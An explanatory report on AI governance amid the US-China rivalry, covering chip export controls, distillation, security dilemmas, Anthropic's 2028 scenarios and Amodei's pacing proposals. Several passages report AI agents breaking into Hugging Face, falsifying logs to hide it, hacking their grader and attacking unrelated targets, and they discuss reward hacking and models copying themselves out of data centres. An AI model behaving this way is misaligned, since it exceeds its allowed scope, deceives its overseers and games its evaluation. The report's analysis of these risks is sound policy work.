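# AI governance under lasting rivalry with China: staying ahead, binding rules and coordinated restraint

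## The rivalry and the terms of the debate

The United States and China lead the world in developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and they compete over it as a source of wealth, military power and political influence. Many people who shape AI policy expect that competition to continue for the foreseeable future. They disagree about how it should affect AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company commitments and international agreements that steer how people build and use AI. The term covers measures as different as an American rule on chip sales, a Chinese requirement that chatbots respect party doctrine, a company's decision to hold back a dangerous model, and a hotline between two governments.

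### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. These models can write, program, analyse documents and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The main American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), ByteDance, Tencent and Zhipu AI. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 drew attention in June 2026 because, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), it could match models like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at working independently on tasks. Chinese developers often publish "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can then remove the safeguards.

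In both countries, companies rather than ministries develop AI, and the governments influence that work through money, law and control over supplies. The companies also compete with others in their own country. When Anthropic built a model with unusual hacking ability in spring 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, relayed reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. Most estimates also put the gap between the two countries at a matter of months.

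### Compute, export controls and distillation

Compute is the processing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a larger American lead, says that compute matters most. More compute has brought better models for over a decade, and serving customers takes compute too. Researchers also need chips for experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a chip shortage also slows work on algorithms that could help make up for it.

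American and allied companies dominate the supply of the best chips. Nvidia designs them in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that TSMC uses. This gives the US government leverage through export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or related services abroad. Chinese developers have found ways round the controls, such as renting data centres in other countries.

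Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model acquires much of the strong model's ability at lower cost. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and the dispute is over distilling a competitor's. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models. Anthropic has a commercial stake because it competes with the labs it accuses.

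A country's lead in AI is usually measured as the number of months a rival needs to match its best models. Distillation shortens that lead because the rival can learn from the leading models' outputs. The rival still needs many chips to use what it has copied, so Anthropic expects chip controls to hinder distillation as well.

### A security dilemma over Claude Mythos

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm. This can happen even if neither wants a fight, because tools of defence can also be used for attack and neither government can be sure what the other intends.

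Claude Mythos Preview, the model with the hacking ability that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a recent example. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the model had independently found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, an online media library. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but set up a consortium, Project Glasswing, whose members would use it to find and repair unknown flaws before attackers could exploit them. The members that the Council on Foreign Relations named, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were all American.

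For the members this was defence, but a system that finds security flaws to fix them can also find them to break in. Officials in Beijing worried that someone would turn Mythos against China, according to anonymous accounts in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. Americans have the same fear about China. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The Next Web reported that Beijing was drawing up a response but had not yet acted, so the episode is better evidence that the two sides fear each other than that they are arming against each other.

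This kind of fear is hard to calm with facts. A government can count a rival's planes and missiles, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can assess the same models and disagree about who is stronger.

### Arms races, decisive advantage and loss of control

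In an arms race, rivals build up military power unusually fast in response to each other. A security dilemma can drive one, but so can ambition alone. Scholars dispute whether the term fits the competition over AI, much of which is commercial.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The usual account of how AI could provide one starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people. AGI systems take over AI research, each generation helps build a better one, and their owner soon has superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Rendall and colleagues describe the military fears that follow. A superintelligence might locate and destroy an enemy's missile submarines or run an impenetrable missile defence, and either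 would defeat the enemy's nuclear deterrent. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence.

"Superintelligence" has also acquired a looser meaning. *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, an article from Vietnam's national radio, VOV, reports that the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general, and that an executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to prefer "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence" in non-legal communications. American officials who announce talks on super intelligence therefore usually mean talks on AI.

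Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. Developers train models partly by rewarding results, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. One small-scale warning came in 2026, when nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to VOA, citing Reuters. The larger fear is that systems too capable for anyone to contain will behave similarly. A state could then reach superintelligence first and still not be in charge, which is why Rendall and colleagues consider any analysis of the rivalry that omits this possibility "drastically incomplete".

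### Why many expect the rivalry to last

Both governments have said they want to lead in AI. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 treats technological leadership as a matter of national security, and President Donald Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2017, the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A government can want to lead in AI without sprinting towards superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign of a Chinese sprint. But the agreements of 2026 have not changed either government's wish to lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a new understanding with Beijing on military AI had nothing to do with the competition for supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

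The differences between the two political systems raise moral questions that a trade deal cannot settle. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, points to Chinese regulations that require frontier systems to "uphold core socialist values", and fears that Chinese products will spread surveillance-state practices to the countries that buy them. He also thinks American AI may currently erode democratic values more than it supports them. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always depended on large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and that powerful AI could do that work without them. People who accept this argument see a Chinese lead as more than a commercial setback that next year's products might reverse.

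The two governments also distrust each other, even when their leaders get on well. After Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments spoke of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their statements and found that they meant different things by it. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Asia Times (2026) reported that commentators in China mostly conclude from such measures that Chinese companies must become self-sufficient. If they did, Washington would have less to bargain with.

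The state of the competition also discourages concessions. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", an assurance that covers only their time in power.

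None of this proves that the rivalry is permanent. The contest between the United States and the Soviet Union also looked permanent for four decades, until the Soviet Union dissolved.

### How the rivalry could end

Arguments about AI policy tend to rest on an assumption, often unstated, about how the contest with China will turn out. Some people assume one side can win for good. Drexel calls this "breakaway dominance" and traces the idea to cases like Britain's industrial revolution, when a technological lead spread British institutions, law and language across the globe. For the same thing to happen with AI, the winner would need a breakthrough it could defend, and Drexel doubts one exists. Chinese labs follow American ones within months, and the American nuclear monopoly, which many of the bomb's developers expected to endure, lasted four years.

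Others assume that the contest never ends. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because a race has a finish line, and instead describes a continuing struggle over whose models are best, who makes the most use of them and whose systems the rest of the world runs on. The company is not entirely consistent about this. It also hopes to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 and expects compute, algorithms and allies to reinforce that lead over time, but a lead that kept growing by itself would look a lot like a victory.

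The rivals could also agree on limits. Drexel recalls that an agreement on nuclear weapons seemed fanciful early in the Cold War, yet Washington and Moscow came to accept a non-proliferation treaty, test bans and inspections because each saw an interest in them. They stayed enemies throughout. Such limits only have to rule out some ways of pursuing a rivalry, not end it.

The right policy depends heavily on which assumption is correct. Suppose that nobody can win for good, and that an American company gains a year on its Chinese competitors by skipping safety tests. A year later the competitors have the same capability, but the untested systems are still running and everyone has learned that skipping tests brings an advantage. In that case a sprint gives only a temporary lead, and rules must work for decades, through changes of government and changes in who is ahead.

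If a year's lead can decide everything, the rivalry lasts only until one side wins, so nobody can coherently claim that it is both permanent and winner-take-all. A safety rule that delays the leading side by a year could then make it lose the whole contest, and the trailing state has a motive to attack before its rival wins. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war to forestall a decisive shift in power, though they see reasons to doubt that a nuclear power would do so over AI today.

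A temporary lead may still be worth having. Drexel, who is sceptical about dominance, calls the Manhattan Project indispensable because it would have been catastrophic for America's adversaries to get the bomb first. Anthropic wants a lead of one or two years to give democracies time to set the rules. The value of the lead then depends on how its holder uses the time.

### Three positions on what to do

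Those who want democracies to stay ahead, including Anthropic, say the United States and its allies should keep developing frontier AI and widen their lead through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. They fear a Chinese lead would spread automated repression, and they think talks with Beijing go best from a position of strength.

Supporters of binding rules say that governments should hold AI developers to safety requirements even while the rivalry continues. They argue that if the competition never ends, an exemption granted for the sake of competing would be permanent.

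Supporters of coordinated restraint want the rivals to agree to limit, slow or forgo some AI development, with verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying. They believe a race to superintelligence could end in a loss of control that would ruin everyone, including the apparent winner.

The positions overlap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He would have democracies slow down only as much as the American lead allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for that and getting no clear answer from any of them.

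### Turning points

- July 2017: China's State Council published a national AI plan with the goal of world leadership by 2030.
- October 2022: the US government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- November 2024: the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones, and American technology shares fell sharply.
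- May 2026: Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- September 2026: the two met in Washington, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents.
- November 2026: they met in Shenzhen, after which Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

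## The case for democracies staying ahead of China

The people who want the United States and its allies to keep building frontier AI include executives at AI companies, officials in the Trump administration and consultants who advise business. They disagree about a good deal, but most of them would accept some version of this argument:

1. Frontier AI will shift military and economic power towards the countries that have the best of it.
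2. An authoritarian state could use it to automate repression that now needs human enforcers.
3. Whoever leads in AI will shape the norms for its use.
4. China will not stop if others do.
5. Therefore democracies must keep building frontier AI and keep a lead over China.

### Power, repression and norms

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, imagines AI systems equal to a country of 100 million geniuses. Their owner could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones and intelligence. He thinks a nation three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing American marines of the Second World War. His company, Anthropic, adds that a government can deploy a new AI capability within weeks. It also expects AI to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would widen a country's lead in other technologies. China's army already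 buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

Dictators need human enforcers to carry out repression, and these enforcers cost money and sometimes refuse orders. Many regimes have fallen when their soldiers stopped obeying. Amodei expects AI to remove both limits. A surveillance system could infer every citizen's private views from data that is already widely available, and an automated drone army would carry out orders that soldiers might refuse. Opponents of such a government would have no security forces to win over, and Amodei warns that the repression could be permanent.

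Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that officers alone could not have managed. But the authorities there also recruited tens of thousands of police, so the example shows technology extending the reach of human enforcers, and the claim that it will replace them is still a forecast. Amodei has the same fear about the United States, and wants it to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against its own people.

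The claim about norms is vaguer. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the country that leads in AI would shape the global order of this century. Such influence would most likely come through products. People who use a model are subject to its makers' decisions about what it will discuss and whose requests it will refuse, and governments that buy a country's systems tend to adopt its technical standards too. If so, influence depends on who has the most users, which may not be the country with the best model.

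"We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Chhabra offers some evidence that China won't, citing an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in core technologies and seize the initiative in AI. The speech shows that China means to catch up, but it is weaker evidence of how China would respond if the United States offered to slow down too.

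### From an essay series to official policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential early version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness". He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He argued that automated AI researchers might then make a decade of progress in a year, and that whoever owned them would soon have superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage.

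Aschenbrenner valued a lead partly for safety. He expected a dangerous year of explosive AI progress, and he thought a country two months ahead would have to rush through it, while a country two years ahead could stop and fix problems. He complained that American labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them, and he predicted that the US government would eventually run the work as a national project. He wanted America to offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for limits once it was safely ahead. He had just founded an firm that invests on the expectation of AGI, so he stood to gain if investors took his forecast seriously.

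In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". The plan compared the contest to the space race and promised lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, stricter enforcement of chip controls, and exports of American chips, models and applications to allies as a package. Its central claim, quoted in American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, is that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The administration therefore aimed for size and reach as much as for the best model.

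By autumn 2026 officials were speaking in more absolute terms. On 8 September Bessent said "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" and added that America's large defence budget would not protect the country, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. On 12 September Amodei published his call for pacing, and Trump rejected it a day later. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he wanted to keep America's lead over China and thought that winning would itself help to address the risks. He did not explain how. He conceded that the authorities "can put guardrails" on AI, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that America opposed "any form of globalist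 regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

Both men had a political reason to talk this way. Many American towns were fighting data centre construction, and The Straits Times suggested that Bessent was addressing the projects' opponents. Unpopular data centres are easier to defend if national survival depends on them. Anger over data centres and electricity prices then helped Democrats win seats in the midterm elections, according to Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. The same article called Trump perhaps the industry's biggest champion. Trump and his allies, in turn, dismiss the AI executives' warnings as overblown or self-serving, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported.

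### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic made the fullest statement of the case in its paper *2028*, which it published in May 2026. The company expects transformative AI by 2028, meaning systems that would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". Bessent and Aschenbrenner describe a contest that somebody wins, whereas Anthropic's contest without a finish line has four fronts:

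- Intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models.
- Domestic adoption: which countries make the best use of AI in business and government.
- Global distribution: whose chips and models the world economy runs on.
- Resilience: which countries stay politically stable while AI transforms their economies.

Anthropic considers model intelligence most important because it expects the most capable models to have the largest geopolitical effects and attract the most customers. It concedes that China could take the lead with slightly weaker models if it adopted them faster and sold them cheaply abroad. It mentions resilience but doesn't examine it, even though the fight over data centres suggests that America may struggle with it.

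In the paper's good scenario, Washington has tightened chip controls, stopped most smuggling and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. In 2028, an American lab makes an advance as large as Claude Mythos, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to secure their networks and set rules for frontier AI. More countries want to partner with the leader, which expands the market for American AI and the group of states that sets the norms. Washington can then press Beijing on AI governance and trade.

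In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China deploys AI across its economy and armed forces faster than America does. In this scenario, Chinese military hackers have broken into critical infrastructure in most countries, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across much of the developing world.

The gap in the bad scenario is close to the one Anthropic estimated when it wrote the paper, with American models at least several months ahead. On this view, a few months matter more once the models can do more damage. The two futures differ only in what American policymakers do. Anthropic does not describe a future in which Washington tightens every control and China catches up anyway, or one in which America gets its two-year lead and wastes it.

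The company argues that if Chinese labs are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to pass safety laws for fear of losing their lead. It wants a large lead to relieve the pressure on both.

Trump's behaviour only partly fits this argument. He refused to slow the industry, citing China, as Anthropic would predict, but he also insisted that America was ahead and said he wanted to keep it there. Much of the pressure on companies also comes from domestic competitors, and export controls won't stop OpenAI from catching up with Anthropic. Those who share Anthropic's view can answer that they have in mind a more comfortable lead than a few months. They can also point out that Congress can bind every American developer with a single law, but can't bind Chinese developers. Amodei has proposed such a law, which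 would require outside testing of the most powerful models.

Anthropic also says that talks with China on AI safety go best when America is far ahead. In a speech at the Economic Club of New York in June 2026, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. He also said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was leading, according to a hostile account on a Chinese news site, 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026). That is one official's reading of China's motives, but it is plausible, because the country behind has good reason to want limits that would slow the leader. However, a lead also gives its holder less reason to accept limits. Anthropic hopes that democracies will obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, but a government that is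 confident of getting such terms can hold out for better ones.

Anthropic would profit from nearly everything it recommends. Chip controls and a law against distillation would hold back its competitors, and a government campaign to export American AI would bring it customers. It also had investors to please, since its shares began trading publicly in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers in other* (2026). But it has given up some sales for the policy. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world with majority owners based in China.

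### Denying China chips or making others depend on America

Supporters of an American lead disagree about how to keep it. Some want to deny China compute, while others want to spread American chips and models so widely that other countries come to depend on them.

Chhabra's argument for denial is based on what AI development needs. China has plenty of engineers and electricity to spare, and in 2024 it added over ten times as much generating capacity as the United States. It lags badly only in advanced chips and the machines that make them, and America and its allies control the supply of both. He therefore calls access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor that Washington can control. He cites 5G mobile networks as a warning. In his account, Western suppliers filled the gaps in China's supply chain until Chinese companies could compete worldwide, and those companies then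 used subsidies to push the Western ones out.

Denying China chips takes constant work because so many people can make money by evading the restrictions. Anthropic cites federal charges against a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two others for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which was possible because American law covered chip sales but not rentals.

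The US Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 requires suppliers to get an American licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents more than a set amount of computing power to a Chinese-owned company. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips based on their published speed. The restriction also covers chips already installed in a data centre that later starts renting them out in this way. Suppliers must keep records of how each data centre checks who owns its customers.

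The argument for diffusion is that other countries will build their AI on somebody's technology. Once their engineers have learned one supplier's tools and written software for its chips, switching is expensive, so the early seller keeps the customer and gains influence over standards. American Global Strategies, a consultancy that draws on former national security officials, makes this case. It worries that China gives away good models and undercuts American prices, and it calls attempts to slow China "particularly counterproductive". It argues that export controls will hurt China less and America more as Chinese substitutes improve, though it would keep narrow controls on a few critical technologies. The firm advises businesses, and looser controls would benefit any client that sells technology abroad. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has an even more obvious interest in loosening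 them.

Both sides want to sell American AI to friendly countries. Chhabra wants American models to run abroad on American chips in American data centres. The two sides disagree mostly about sales to China. American Global Strategies expects whoever ends up with the largest AI ecosystem to have a significant presence in the Chinese market. Some supporters of chip sales have hoped that Chinese developers would become "addicted" to American technology. Chhabra replies that the Communist Party will not tolerate that dependence and will buy American chips only until China can make its own.

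Anthropic has some evidence for that reply. Beijing launched its main programmes to build a chip industry years before the export controls, which counts against the hope that sales would stop China from building its own industry. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company also dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency, but this is weaker evidence because he wanted the chips. Sales could still delay China's industry, because a Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to buy from Huawei.

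Amodei thinks spreading American technology is too narrow a goal because it treats AI as a trade issue, like telecommunications equipment. He thinks AI could reshape geopolitics even more than nuclear weapons did. He proposes a coalition of democracies whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another, defend one another, and deny the equipment to adversaries. Members would have to renounce AI-powered repression. Other states could join if they met the coalition's standards, and he hopes the benefits would eventually draw in everyone.

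American policy mixes the two strategies. In December 2025 Chhabra asked the administration not to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, but it later allowed H200 sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, then issued a rule on remote access. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as compatible with "the global adoption of American technology". The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A law firm's briefing, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

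On 20 November Trump went much further and threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He wanted to keep the centres out of China's hands, saying "China will take all of them", according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*. But the tax would make it harder to spread American AI abroad, because many foreign customers want their data kept in their own country. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* reports that he singled out Google's plan to invest $15 billion in Finland, a member of NATO. Trump had not yet told his own officials about the tax, according to the Associated Press, so it may never become policy.

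### How much of a lead the premises support

The five-step argument treats not falling behind China and pulling far ahead of it as the same goal, but most of its premises support only not falling behind.

Amodei's comparison of marines and swordsmen is a reason never to be three years behind, but rough equality would be enough to avoid that. The case for a commanding lead also requires evidence that being far ahead brings extra security. Anthropic does claim that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. If China really refuses to stop, that is a reason for America not to stop alone, but it does not rule out a slower pace or an agreement that binds both countries.

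An American lead only delays automated repression inside China, because a government can watch its own citizens with a model that is good enough, even if it isn't the world's best. If China is two years behind, it will have in 2030 whatever America had in 2028. Keeping China short of chips might do more, because monitoring over a billion people takes a great deal of compute whichever model is used. A lead could still protect people in other countries if it kept Chinese surveillance systems from winning customers there or kept China's army from coercing its neighbours. If norms spread through products, that is a reason to sell American AI widely, and a cheap model with many users might do more for American influence than a better one that few can afford.

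The case for a commanding lead therefore rests mainly on Anthropic's claims about safety and bargaining, and on the assumptions that America can gain and hold such a lead and would use it well. Anthropic wants democracies to use the time a lead gives them to set rules for AI, but in Shenzhen President Trump promised to resist international rules. Supporters can fairly reply that his term ends in January 2029, and that his successor would inherit any lead that exists by then and would find it much harder to write rules without one. But that makes the value of the lead depend on an election.

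### Whether the pursuit of a lead looks like a threat

Bessent says that America's defences would be worthless if China pulled away in AI. By the same reasoning, Chinese planners should expect their own defences to be worthless if America pulls away, which is what Anthropic is asking for. Amodei's coalition would put democracies in a strong position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes, and Beijing is unlikely to see that as friendly.

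Some prominent Chinese figures describe the American lead as a threat. Victor Gao, vice-president of a think tank called the Centre for China and Globalisation, said that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and that this was why China was seeking leadership itself, according to NDTV Profit. He added that China could use its control of rare earths, metals that high-tech manufacturers need, against American AI. Gao does not speak for the government, and Xi was milder in July, saying that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But Gao's threat about rare earths has a basis in policy. In June 2026 China restricted exports to ten American companies, including two rare-earth producers. It also barred 46 American companies from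 government contracts, in retaliation for the Pentagon labelling Chinese technology companies as military ones.

Chhabra argues that American restraint would not calm Beijing. He says the Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies and has no interest in coexistence, so it will push as hard as it can whatever Washington does. Anthropic says it hopes for peaceful relations and objects only to powerful authoritarian governments having frontier AI. Amodei would also keep his coalition open to new members. That might reassure a hesitant neutral country, but China could join only if the Communist Party gave up methods it uses to stay in power.

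Chhabra's point is the strongest of these, because China set its goal of leading the world in AI five years before the chip controls. But a government can pursue the same goal with ordinary budgets or as a national emergency, and he does not rule out that an American drive for dominance would affect which of these China chooses. A supporter of denying China chips could accept this and still prefer an alarmed China without chips to a calm one with them, but that preference makes sense only as long as the controls work.

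## The case for binding AI rules while the rivalry lasts

Supporters of binding AI rules want them to apply while the rivalry with China lasts, whether or not Beijing adopts the same ones. Many of them accept that the United States must keep up with China. Governments sometimes suspend ordinary rules during a war because they expect to restore them when it ends. Supporters think this reasoning fails for a rivalry with no end in sight, because a safety rule postponed until the competition is over may never take effect.

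A rule is binding if a government can enforce it against a company that would rather ignore it. Some binding rules are easy to comply with, such as a duty to publish a safety plan. Others are drastic, such as giving an agency the power to stop a company from training a model. People who argue about whether rules would cause America to lose its lead often have different rules in mind.

### What rules protect and what they cost

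A serious accident could easily hurt the developer's own country first. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company headquartered in New York, and America's lead over China did not protect it. The leading country also faces each new danger first, because it runs the most capable systems before anyone else can study them.

Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei thinks a country can use part of its lead to work on safety. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if America were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safer and still be ahead. He conceded in the same interview that China would jump ahead if America simply slowed itself down.

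Some safety rules also help America compete. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander points to SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to report how they protect the trained parameters of unreleased models. The precautions that stop an AI system from copying itself out of a data centre also make it harder for a Chinese spy to copy it.

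SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties, and tell the government if the models could. Alexander guesses that the tests might cost $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train, or about a thousandth of the training cost. People at AI companies told him that delays and staff time bring the total closer to 1%. He adds another 1% for the rules that safety advocates are likely to want next, such as outside audits.

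If America could train a model ten times as large as China's best before these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large afterwards. The inputs are guesses, but such laws would matter much to the rivalry only if those guesses were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Alexander cites an estimate that selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage in computing power to about two to one.

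He is more worried about laws like Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. Such a law slows the adoption of AI across the economy, where he expects China to be strongest, and does little to make frontier models safer.

### Why Amodei came to favour a slowdown

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws and export controls were "not enough". In September, after two developments had changed his mind, he went further and called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

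One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei fears that it could happen too fast for people to understand and control the results.

The other was the attack on Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the program that graded them, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same motives could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

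His forecast assumes that agents will become more capable without becoming better behaved or better contained. The incident supports common safety standards more clearly than slower progress, because tighter isolation might have contained these agents. Amodei replies that similar, milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that companies need time to fix their causes.

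In 2023 he saw little sense in the calls for a pause, because models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent. Slowing down to study them would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate, and he thinks one or two extra years of this research could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

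### Three steps and five principles

The September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company gives outside experts, such as the testing organisation METR, lasting access to its offices and systems so that they can check whether it does what it claims. The Indian Express reports that at Anthropic they would have desks, badges and company laptops.
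2. Democratic coordination: companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law, so Amodei wants an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

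Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised that his company would admit evaluators too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which turns the plan into five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, and Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, describe what each would require:

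1. Risk assessment: a company assesses a frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, because an unreleased model can also go wrong or fall into a thief's hands.
2. Testing and auditing: a government agency, or an outside body that it licenses, tests models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The government can block a release or even a training run.
3. Embedded evaluators: the access that Anthropic promised voluntarily becomes a legal duty for every frontier company.
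4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: a company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build a more capable one.
5. Pacing the frontier: a company may not train or deploy a more capable model until its safety measures meet the standard for that level of ability.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. People would have two or three months to study a new model before it helped design another. For the fifth principle, he had also considered capping the computing power that companies use for research into better models. He now prefers safety thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh observes that the power to block training, combined with these thresholds, comes close to a licensing system for frontier AI.

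Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also says a company that obeys the law should still have to pay for harm it causes through carelessness, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

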